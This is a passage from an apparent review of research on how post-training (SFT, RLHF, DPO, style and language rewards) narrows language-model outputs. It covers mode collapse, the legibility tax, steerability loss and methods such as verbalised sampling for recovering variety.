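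DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* compares runs with and without it on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model mixed languages more and more as training continued without the reward, but its language stayed stable with it. Maths performance was comparable with the reward, and programming performance was slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the slight drop because people preferred the more readable text.

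Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, found a larger loss of capability in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. After reinforcement learning on German maths problems, the model averaged 61.4% on a maths test in six languages, but it had stopped reasoning in German. When they rewarded reasoning in the right language as heavily as a correct answer, and also instructed the model to use that language, it almost always did, but accuracy fell to 52.0%. In one example about a cake sale, the unconstrained model reasoned mostly in English and reached the correct profit of $78. The constrained model worked in German, added up the takings wrongly and answered $76.

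An instruction without the reward lowered accuracy only to 60.5%, but the German-trained model did not follow that instruction on German questions and never reasoned in German. A model trained on Chinese problems did follow it, switching from no Chinese reasoning to almost entirely Chinese, and its average accuracy fell from 61.3% to 53.7%. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from reasoning in a less suitable language, whether a reward or a prompt causes the switch.

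In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used a rule that scored any answer in the wrong language or format −1, even if it was correct. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 39.9% accuracy across ten languages with the language rule and 50.5% without it. But without the rule, the model stopped using all five non-English languages it was training on, and only 9.3% of its attempts were both correct and in the user's language, compared with 36.9% under the rule. Whether the rule reduced capability depends on whether the user needs to read the reasoning.

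A softer rule in the same work, which gave 90% of the reward for a correct answer and 10% for the right language, produced an informative accident. The 7-billion-parameter model learned to use four of the five languages but kept avoiding Korean:

| Language of the question | Reasoned in that language | Accuracy with the soft language reward | Accuracy when rewarded only for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
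| Japanese | 91% | 47.0% | 66.1% |
| Thai | 90% | 50.0% | 65.8% |
| French | 99.5% | 57.9% | 65.7% |
| Portuguese | 99% | 61.5% | 66.8% |
| Korean | 0% | 66.9% | 65.2% |

Accuracy fell in every language that the model switched to and rose slightly in the one it didn't. All five languages shared the same training run and reward, so a general training fault is unlikely to explain the pattern. The drop in accuracy also varied, from about 5 points in Portuguese to 19 in Japanese.

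More training can recover some of the loss. With the strict rule, an extra reward for following its own English reasoning and two rounds of training, the larger model averaged 63.7% across the ten languages, up from 58.9% after the first round. The version rewarded only for correctness averaged 65.4% after just one round, so the final gap of under two points understates the loss.

### Why a small style bonus can still dominate

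Several of these experiments used GRPO, which has a feature that can make even a tiny style reward influential. The algorithm samples a group of answers to one prompt and computes each answer's advantage by comparing its reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct and score 1, and four of them earn a bonus of 0.01 for using the right language. The mean is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the four answers with the bonus have an advantage of +1 and the other four have −1. A bonus of 0.5, or any other size, would give the same advantages. Once the model gets a problem right every time, the update depends entirely on style. A KL penalty still limits how far the model shifts toward the rewarded style.

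*CORA* (2026) reports this pattern in models that reason about images, which received an extra reward when their reasoning agreed with their final answer. Late in training, the answers in a group differed little in correctness but considerably in consistency, so the consistency reward could dominate the advantage. Adding the two rewards together produced lower accuracy than computing their advantages separately. *Video-R2* (2025) also found that a stronger consistency reward came "at a clear cost to overall accuracy". Consistency is a desirable property rather than a style, but a bonus for lists or warmth would enter the formula in the same way.

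### Rewards for format and for answers that are easy to check

A model can make large gains while being rewarded for format. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, was rewarded equally for correctness and for putting its reasoning between two tags. During training, its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek reports no run without the format reward, so a small loss in capability could have gone unnoticed. The format reward also didn't restrict how the model wrote its reasoning between the tags.

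Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check restricts it much more. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a game in which a helpful "prover" model is trained to write correct solutions that a smaller "verifier" model accepts, while a sneaky prover is trained to write wrong ones that it accepts. The verifier learns to tell them apart, so the helpful prover has to make its reasoning easy to follow. People also found the resulting solutions easier to check, but the prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a loss known as the "legibility tax".

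*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the legibility tax in the original experiment was about 20 points on school-level maths, with an accuracy of 60% instead of 80%. When Kim and Lee repeated the comparison with Llama 2 7B, a model trained only for correctness solved 57.0% of the problems, and one trained with a similar prover-verifier game solved 22.3%.

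They then divided the work between two models: one could solve the problem in any way, and the other rewrote its solution in a form the verifier could check. This pair solved 56.9%, so the tax almost disappeared. The result suggests that the legible style does little harm when a model adopts it after finding the answer. However, Kim and Lee measured only accuracy and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also say that their single prover had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may have caused much of the loss.

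### Training one side of a disagreement

In the experiments on warmth, language and legibility, training mainly affected accuracy. Dierking and colleagues tested steerability instead. They trained models towards one side of a disagreement about values, then asked them to take the other side.

The questions came from CDEval, a collection of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. The answers reflect six contrasts in values, such as individual choice against obligations to a group. For each contrast, the researchers trained two copies of a model, one towards each side, and tested both on questions they hadn't seen. They counted a question as steerable only if the model chose the matching answer under both instructions, one for each side.

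After SFT, Llama 3.1 chose the trained side on 100% of the new questions when the prompt expressed no preference. Steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%, because the model kept choosing that side even when told to take the other. The results were nearly the same for questions about work and family, two topics that training had not included, so the model had learned to favour the value itself.

Training with preferences or a reward had similar effects, and the strength of the KL penalty (β) made a large difference. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini took the trained side by default almost every time at every β, but its steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. So a narrow default doesn't always mean a model has lost the alternatives. In the RLHF runs on Llama, the trained side rose from 52% of default answers at β = 0.2 to 92% at β = 0.001, and steerability fell faster with a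 weaker penalty.

The RLHF runs also amplified the majority preference. When Dierking and colleagues reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% of the training questions, the reward model still favoured the majority side on most questions. At β = 0.001, the policy took that side 93% of the time, as often as when the preferences were unanimous. With 45% of the questions reversed, the reward model's preferences were weak and inconsistent, but the policy still took the majority side 70% of the time.

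### Recognising the other side

A model might fail to take the other side because it refuses, or because it can no longer tell which answer belongs to that side. To find out which, the researchers described one side at a time and asked the model which answer matched it. The share of questions on which Llama matched both sides correctly fell from 76% to 11% after SFT. When Llama couldn't match the answers, it could rarely follow the instruction to take the other side either, so refusal explained only a small part of the loss.

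They then trained the collapsed models only on these recognition questions. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models still defaulted to the trained side on 90% of questions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that poor recognition had caused the loss, because the recognition prompts closely resembled the steering prompts and the training could have carried over directly to steering.

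A second experiment weakens that explanation further. The researchers trained Llama on political survey questions to favour the majority view of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability, the model's ability to express a group's view on request, fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition, its ability to identify which group held a view, rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training again restored steerability, to 66%.

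### From viewpoints to styles

These models lost access to a viewpoint rather than a style, and the loss was largest when they chose between two given options. It was much smaller in open-ended writing, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. A language model rated how well the SFT-trained Llama argued for the opposing side, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with that side, and the rating fell from 6.3 to 5.1. A model that always picked the planned trip could therefore still write in favour of a flexible one, though less strongly.

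The effect of the penalty didn't carry over to free text either. All the RLHF runs became less steerable as training continued, but those with the weakest penalty ended up more steerable than most of the others. The steerability rating was 5.4 at β = 0.001 and 4.3 at β = 0.1. At both settings, about a third of the free-text answers were malformed and weren't counted, so these figures are less reliable than the SFT figures.

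Changing style may also be easier than changing viewpoint. To prioritise group harmony, a model must work out which action fits, while avoiding lists needs no such judgement. If recognising the fitting action is the main difficulty, a model trained to write lists might still avoid them when asked. But Huang and colleagues' German-trained model suggests that a style can become just as hard to change. Before training, it answered German questions in German about 95% of the time. Afterwards it never did, even when explicitly told to, although its reward had favoured English only because English reasoning led to more correct answers. The Chinese-trained model also stopped using Chinese, but went back to it when asked.

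### What the costly styles have in common

The experiments measured different things, so their costs are only roughly comparable:

| Trained style or viewpoint | Method | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone, Ibrahim and colleagues | SFT | Original model | 7.4 points more errors, or 11.9 with sad users |
| Cold tone, Ibrahim and colleagues | SFT | Original model | From 3 points more errors to 13 fewer |
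| Warm tone, Shi and colleagues | SFT | Training on the unaltered answers | Almost none on three knowledge tests |
| Language of the question, *DeepSeek-R1* | RL | Same training without the language reward | Maths comparable, programming slightly worse |
| Language of the question, Huang and colleagues | RL | Same training without the instruction or language reward | 9.4 points lower accuracy |
| Language of the question, *Think Natively*, smaller model | RL | Same training without the language reward | 10.6 points lower accuracy |
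| Solutions that are easy to check, Kim and Lee | RL | Training for correctness only | 34.7 points lower accuracy |
| One side of a value disagreement, Dierking and colleagues | SFT | Original model | Steerability down from 88% to 0.9% with printed options |

Accuracy fell most when the style constrained the model's reasoning. A model that has to reason in Japanese, or in steps simple enough for a weak verifier, can't use some methods that would have worked better. The loss nearly vanished when a separate model applied the style afterwards. If this explanation is right, a reward model that favours lists should do less harm when it affects only the final summary than when it affects the reasoning too. However, programming performance fell in DeepSeek's earlier run even though the helpfulness reward scored only summaries.

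The loss also depends on how well the model already works in the favoured style. The 7-billion-parameter model lost much less in Portuguese than in Japanese. The Japanese loss was about as large as the 20-point gap between lists and prose in the theoretical example, so gaps of that size can occur in practice. The strict language rule also shows that overall improvement can hide a loss. Training with the rule raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 37.3% to 39.9%, so a comparison with the starting model would have missed the 10.6-point loss.

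The warm models could still do maths, so the harm from warmth training needs a different explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human writing, warm language often accompanies an unwillingness to contradict people, so a model that learns one may learn the other. Cold language lacks this association, which would explain why training on it did little harm. By this reasoning, a preference for confident language might lead a model to guess more often, while a preference for bold headings might do very little harm. None of these experiments deliberately trained models to use lists, headings or extra length, although audits find that reward models often favour them.

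## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

Researchers compare versions of the same model from before and after each stage of post-training to find out where ordinary models lose variety. They give every version the same prompts, draw several outputs for each prompt and measure how much the outputs differ. If variety drops sharply between two versions, something in the stage between them probably caused the drop.

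These comparisons are hard to interpret because each stage changes several things at once. SFT brings new example answers and a conversational format as well as a new training method. Preference training often makes answers longer, which distorts many measures of diversity. A biased reward could therefore explain a drop in variety after preference training, but so could other changes. Developers also seldom publish the intermediate versions, so outsiders have sometimes compared the wrong models or misunderstood how a developer trained them.

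### A mistaken attribution to RLHF

The early debate about RLHF began with a model that many people wrongly believed OpenAI had trained with RLHF. In 2022, janus compared this model, text-davinci-002, with davinci, a base version of GPT-3. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The newer model also tended to return to the same endings. When janus rewrote a sentence early in its answer about whether bugs are real, the rest of the text reflected the change but usually still ended by leaving the matter up to the individual, in almost the same words. janus called such endings "attractors" and had not found any in the base model, even at a low temperature.

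*Mysteries of mode collapse* originally attributed the collapse to RLHF in its title. After hearing from several credible sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, janus changed the title and added a correction. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a 2023 reply from Conjecture, where janus had done the original work, explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. This is a form of SFT, but the raters' tastes could still have influenced the model through the choice of samples.

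The reply also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that it didn't settle on 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the two newer models were not consistently more predictable than the base model, davinci. In another of janus's examples, a story about a chatbot's lawyer, text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator walk out early. davinci did the same in six of ten attempts, though at a low temperature of 0.3.

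These tests are weak evidence that RLHF preserves variety. They measure how predictable the next token is, and one commenter pointed out that this could miss the collapse in the wedding story. The model's next token might have been no more predictable than any other model's, even though every story ended at a wedding. The same commenter had found that text-davinci-003's poems varied much less than text-davinci-002's. Others noted that both models came from code-davinci-002, not davinci, so the comparison had used the wrong base model. Adding code-davinci-002 changed the results little. The exchange did establish that a model can collapse without RLHF.

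### RLHF and SFT on the same task

Kirk and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the summarisation models themselves. They first fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, then trained this SFT model with RLHF at β = 0.05, using human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. They also applied best-of-n sampling to the SFT model, using the same reward model to pick one of 16 summaries of each post.

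Judged by GPT-4 instead of humans, the RLHF model did better than the SFT model on Reddit posts and on news articles, which neither model had trained on. Kirk and colleagues also tested existing general instruction-following models. In those tests, RLHF maintained performance much better than SFT on the least familiar requests, which combined several steps in one instruction.

RLHF made summaries of the same post much more alike, in both words and meaning. It also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. Kirk and colleagues believe this is the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes collapse across prompts. A third measure, of whether outputs imply or contradict one another, showed no meaningful difference.

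The best-of-16 summaries help separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning. The same reward model chose them, yet across different posts they were at least as varied in words and meaning as the SFT model's summaries. The reward model's preferences therefore didn't reduce this kind of variety until reinforcement learning optimised for them, which supports the amplification link in the chain. However, choosing from 16 samples is only mild optimisation, with a KL divergence from the SFT model of at most about 1.8, so stronger selection with the same reward model might also have reduced variety.

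When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, summaries of the same post became less varied. This conflicts with the formula for the optimal policy, under which a stronger penalty should bring the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. Either these runs ended some distance from the optimum or something else in the training narrowed the outputs.

The loss of diversity appeared only in summarisation. In early tests on general instructions, the SFT and RLHF models showed no meaningful difference in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers, especially as RLHF models tend to write more. The SFT model may also have already lost variety because it was trained on answers by text-davinci-003. If RLHF had narrowed that model's style, the SFT model could have learned that narrower style.

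### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 allows a much more detailed comparison because its developers released versions from every stage of post-training. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions, all with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summarising, programming, solving maths problems, writing stories and answering questions about contested values.

The versions were trained from the same base model in three ways. Think went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO and reinforcement learning. Instruct went through the same three stages, but its SFT started from Think's SFT version and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, with the written reasoning removed. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

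The table shows how much semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of Think's loss happened during SFT, before any preference training. Its SFT version had only 38% of the base model's diversity. Instruct started from that version, and further SFT on the broader examples raised diversity to 62%, so fine-tuning restored variety that earlier fine-tuning had removed. Instruct's figure of −38 is relative to the base model, so it doesn't show this gain. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the number and breadth of sources, but they could not test this separately because the two sets of examples also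 differed in other ways, such as the removal of written reasoning.

DPO is the only stage that trained the models on preferences, so it is the most relevant to the claim about biased rewards. It removed 23 points from Instruct but only four from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much variety each model had left before DPO. After Think's SFT, preferred and rejected answers were probably both close to the model's usual answer, which left DPO little variety to remove. Instruct's preference data also included pairs judged by a GPT model, and AI judges often favour particular styles.

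The effect of DPO on Instruct's diversity varied widely between tasks. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, diversity fell from 0.28 to 0.08. On stories it fell only from 0.28 to 0.23, and on GSM8K it rose from 0.11 to 0.14. A preference for one style could have caused some of these losses, but so could a preference for better content. Karouzos and colleagues didn't check which styles the preference pairs favoured.

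The reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards, so the study's only test of a reward model that favours one style is an indirect one, through DPO. The stage does test the theory of training without a KL penalty, since neither Think nor Instruct had one. That theory predicts a drift towards the most common right answers, and Instruct's diversity on GSM8K did fall during reinforcement learning, by 37% of the base model's level. But Think became slightly more varied on most tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's diversity had already reached its lowest level, which left it room to explore.

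RL-Zero's average of 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning barely affects variety, because these models may have kept their variety by changing so little. Their accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model. The average also hides large losses on Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests, where three of the six RL-Zero models lost about half of the base model's diversity and the other three lost almost none.

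All these figures come from one family of fairly small models. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled every version at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Using the same temperature makes the comparison more even, but it probably makes the base model look less varied than it is in normal use.

### Better stories, but fewer kinds

Fiction showed the sharpest conflict between quality and variety. For each set of 16 stories, Karouzos and colleagues estimated the effective number of modes, which would be 1 if the stories were identical and 16 if they were completely unrelated. The base model averaged 6.9. The finished Think and Instruct models averaged about 2.6, yet their stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

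GPT-4.1 mini judged these comparisons by reading one story from each model at a time, so it couldn't detect similarities among a model's stories. It may also have favoured the style that post-training produces. Even so, a margin this large probably reflects a real improvement, because base models often stray from the prompt. The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's variety in fiction, but won only about half of their comparisons with it.

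Diversity fell further on PRISM, which asks about contested topics. Think lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity there. But on a measure of logical agreement, its answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. Think may have kept several viewpoints even as its answers became more alike, or it may have been inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell which.

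### Separating fewer errors from less variety

Some of the lost diversity comes only from making fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much on six tasks with automatic checks. If $D_a$ is the diversity of all 16 outputs and $D_c$ that of the correct ones, the share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{after}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{after}}}$$

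Suppose post-training lowers the diversity of all outputs from 0.40 to 0.10 and the diversity of correct outputs from 0.25 to 0.10. Overall diversity falls by 0.30 and diversity among correct outputs falls by 0.15, so half of the loss comes from less varied correct outputs and the other half from removing errors.

The share was 83% on IFEval, 57% to 64% on maths, 38% on MBPP (a set of short programming problems), and below 10% on HumanEval. Narrowing was therefore greatest on IFEval, where an answer can meet the required format with almost any content, and smallest on programming tasks. Diversity among correct answers can be measured only for problems with at least two correct attempts, so on harder tasks the base model's figure comes from an easier set of problems than the finished model's, which weakens the comparison.

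The narrowing made repeated sampling less useful. On GSM8K, choosing the most frequent of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, but Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve. A fairer comparison uses two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems in one attempt. Choosing the most frequent answer added 15 points for an RL-Zero model trained on maths and seven for Think with its written reasoning suppressed. The second model's correct answers were half as varied as the first's.

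Repeated answers can also be harmful when the final answer is chosen by vote. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

On the easier maths problems in GSM8K, every version of Olmo 3, including the base model, solved between 94% and 97% at least once in 16 attempts. Post-training made the Think version's solutions much more alike without noticeably reducing the number of these problems it could solve.

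### Narrow examples and reward-trained teachers

The large losses during SFT suggest that example answers can cause collapse without any reward. If so, training on varied examples should make a model's answers more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this by fine-tuning four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large surveys. It compares how often two answers from a model match with how often two people's answers match.

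Before fine-tuning, three of the four models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more repetitive than people and others more varied, but training on people's solutions moved both towards the human level.

Given enough data, SFT therefore reproduces the variety of its examples, so Think's reliance on two teacher models is a plausible cause of its collapse. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing examples from several models when variety matters.

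This explanation is partly compatible with reward bias. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two teachers, had been trained with a helpfulness reward model. If that reward narrowed R1's style, Think could have learned the narrower style by imitating R1, and the loss would appear in the SFT column. The Olmo comparison can't show whether this happened, because it begins after the teachers had written their answers.

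### Chat templates

Chat models usually receive each message inside a template, a set of markers that separates the user's words from the assistant's. If researchers give a base model plain text but use the template for its post-trained version, they change the prompt as well as the model.

*The Price of Format* (2025) isolates the effect of the template by changing only the prompt given to the same trained model. The full template produced less diverse outputs than a minimal prompt for every model and type of task. The gap persisted in larger Qwen3 models. janus had noticed something similar in text-davinci-002. Its random numbers were fairly evenly spread when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, but much less so when the same code appeared inside a chat.

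A chat template probably narrows a model's outputs by acting as a cue, because the model has learned to give assistant-like answers whenever the template's markers appear. A comparison that applies the template only to the post-trained model may therefore exaggerate how much variety the model has lost in general, though it still describes the outputs chatbot users receive.

### Style in base models

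Alternatively, base models may already write in the style people associate with chatbots. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, compared text from 13 models with large collections of mostly human writing, counting 24 features such as headings, lists, semicolons and the phrase "delve into". On average, the models used numbered lists about 19 times as often as the comparison text, and semicolons only 3% as often.

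Four of the models had both a base and an instruction-tuned version. The table shows how often each version used the features, relative to the comparison text and averaged over all of them:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 times | 104.6 times | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 times | 10.9 times | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 times | 10.6 times | 0.89 |
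| Mistral 7B | 2.9 times | 7.0 times | 0.46 |

Since none of the differences is statistically significant, Mahapatra concludes that post-training doesn't cause the "AI voice", but the data don't support such a strong conclusion. Three of the four averages more than doubled after instruction tuning, and OLMo's rose about thirteenfold. When a change that large isn't significant, the test is too weak to show that two models are alike. The averages are also erratic because a few features dominate them. OLMo's instruction-tuned version used headings about 2,100 times as often as the comparison text, which accounts for most of its average.

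Before any post-training, Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the comparison text, the highest ratio of any model in the study. Mahapatra attributes this to the 15 prompts, which all asked for formal essays on topics such as remote work and climate change, while the comparison text included every kind of writing. People use more headings and stock phrases in essays than elsewhere, so a comparison with human essays on the same topics would be fairer. The study counts how often features appear, not how much a model's outputs differ from one another, so it is evidence about where a style comes from and not about mode collapse.

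### Similarity between different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that models from different companies often give similar answers to open-ended requests. If each company's reward model favoured its own style, the models might have collapsed in different directions. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and drew 50 responses to each from 25 models.

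When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity in meaning between its responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, where identical responses score 1. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described a set of iPhone cases with phrases such as "sleek, without compromising". Two Qwen models gave the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth.

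These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to one request would normally be. Jiang and colleagues give a reference range of 0.1 to 0.2, but it comes from pairs of responses to different requests, which they acknowledge is not a matched baseline. For a fairer comparison, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8, so a real effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with 0.1 to 0.2 suggested.

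Jiang and colleagues described two groups of metaphors in the responses about time, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues later had a language model label responses from 43 of the original models, and found that 90% used the river and 3% used weaving. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot, but suspected that most submissions came from chatbots.

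Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open but suggest shared data or training on other models' output. Reward models that learn from similar raters could also push models in the same direction. Jiang and colleagues tested six reward models on responses that 25 people had each rated. The reward models' scores agreed less with the average human rating when the responses were of similar quality. The team takes this as a sign that reward models overvalue one of several equally good answers, which would support the first link in the chain. However, part of the drop in agreement is statistical, because correlations usually shrink when the items compared differ less. The test also doesn't identify a style that the reward models preferred.

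### Essays written with a model's help

A narrower model can also make its users' writing more alike. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics. The writers worked alone on a third of the essays, with davinci on another third, and with text-davinci-003 on the rest. With either model, they could press a key to see five continuations, then accept and edit one or reject them all.

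The writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from each model, and each contributed roughly a third of the text. Only the feedback-tuned model made the essays significantly more alike:

| Measure | Alone | With davinci | With text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of key points between essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of five-word sequences that were unique | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
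| Share of key points that were unique, at one threshold | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |

In Padmakumar and He's study, the similarity score was only 8% higher for writers using text-davinci-003 than for writers working alone. But the share of key points that repeated others roughly doubled, from about 6% to 12%, at the threshold shown. The increase came mainly from the model's suggestions, and the text that writers added themselves stayed as varied as before. The sampling settings favoured variety, so a low temperature doesn't explain the result.

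The experiment shows that a feedback-tuned model's lack of variety can carry over into what people write, but it does not show that the model's reward caused that lack of variety. Davinci was not the base model for text-davinci-003, an issue that also arose in the dispute over janus's examples, so the two models differed in their earlier training as well as in their use of human feedback.

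## Tests of whether the lost variety is gone or only hidden

A chatbot that always compares time to a river may have lost its other metaphors, or it may still be able to write them but rarely do so. Comparing outputs from before and after post-training can't settle this, because such comparisons draw only a few dozen outputs for each prompt. Training with a KL penalty in theory never lowers an answer's probability to zero, but it can make the answer too rare to find in practice. If training cuts the probability from one in ten to one in 10,000, a hundred attempts would almost certainly have produced the answer before training, but have only about a 1% chance of producing it afterwards.

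The model has lost coverage only if nothing can bring the other metaphors back. Researchers look for hidden variety by changing the sampling settings or the prompt, sampling many more times, or writing the first few words of the answer themselves. Further training can also restore variety, as when Dierking and colleagues retrained one-sided models to recognise the other side, but it is a weaker test of what the model could already do.

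### Temperature and written reasoning

The simplest test is to raise the temperature, but this did not restore variety in text-davinci-002 in 2022. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus explains that the model's top token was so much more likely than the others that a temperature high enough to close the gap also made nonsense likely. But most of the runner-up tokens were still reasonable words, despite having probabilities close to zero. Training seemed to have made the reasonable alternatives much less likely while still ranking them above nonsense.

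A better prompt could sometimes bring suppressed abilities back. When the prompt engineer Riley Goodside asked GPT-3 to describe the shapes of letters, it kept describing the same rectangles and lines in different arrangements, as if it didn't know what letters look like. janus suspected that Goodside had used text-davinci-002, and gave that model a prompt whose examples each described a letter differently. Its descriptions then became fairly accurate.

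Karouzos and colleagues tested whether written reasoning leads reasoning models to give the same answer each time. They started each reply from the Think versions of Olmo 3 with an empty reasoning section, so that the model answered directly. The answers stayed about as similar in meaning as before. Fiction regained only about 14% of the diversity it had lost in post-training. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on HumanEval.

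Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't fix the collapse on their own, but they tested only one such change, and Think had not been trained to handle it. Different prompts recover more variety. The experiment is still good evidence that the reasoning format isn't the cause of the collapse.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose options at random with stated probabilities, and repeated each request 200 times. When told to pick a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability, the model gave the same number in 94.3% of calls. When told to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, it chose A every time. Swapping the probabilities made it choose B every time, so it was partly following the instruction.

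A higher temperature would not have helped much. On some tasks, the model's first choice was more than a million times as likely as its second. At a temperature of 2, the highest the developer's interface allows, the odds would still be about 1,100 to 1. A 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, which would also make many irrelevant tokens likely.

Jang and colleagues then compared ten prompts, measuring error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. Eight prompts asked for one choice per call, and some also named the bias or gave the model an algorithm to follow. Each had an average error of at least 0.43. The other two prompts asked for the whole distribution in one call, either as probabilities or as a list of sample choices, and their average error was 0.03.

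Describing the distribution was easy in these tasks because the prompt had already stated it. Opinion surveys are a harder test. On 100 survey questions, Jang and colleagues first had the model answer as each of 100 imagined people, a common way to simulate a survey. The simulated answers differed from the real responses by 0.46 on average. When the researchers instead asked the model to describe how the public would respond, the error was 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where these descriptions were least accurate, they were closer to the real responses than the simulated answers were.

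Rewording the question also recovered some variety. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing and the persona's position in the prompt between calls, the error in the simulated surveys fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only the spacing, punctuation and opening words had much less effect.

Base models also sampled imperfectly. In three model families, the average error was about 0.20 before instruction tuning and 0.34 to 0.54 after it. One of these, Mistral 7B, had reportedly gone through SFT without RLHF, yet its error still rose from 0.20 to 0.45, so a biased reward model is not necessary for this failure.

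### Verbalised sampling

Zhang and colleagues use a model's ability to describe a distribution in a general method called verbalised sampling. They prompt the model for five stories instead of one, each with a numerical probability, and tell it to sample either from the full distribution of possible responses or only from those with a probability below 10%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to whatever prompt it receives. If so, a request for one joke about coffee should produce a single familiar joke, while a request for several jokes with probabilities should produce something like the range of jokes the model saw before post-training. In their test, they asked for the name of a US state. Ordinary prompts kept producing California and Texas, but the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet wrote when asked for them closely matched how often each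 state appears in a large collection of training text.

In creative writing, verbalised sampling made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as ordinary prompting did. One task was to write a story beginning "Without a goodbye". In three examples from ordinary prompting, a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves a cold bed behind. With verbalised sampling, the stories were about an email from a childhood friend, the last star going out and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

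Zhang and colleagues also tested verbalised sampling on successive versions of Tülu 3 70B, which they asked to continue poems. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so the DPO version kept only 23.8% of the base model's diversity. With verbalised sampling, the score stayed at around 30% through all the stages of post-training, and the DPO version kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity. In this case, changing the prompt therefore recovered most of the diversity that preference training had removed.

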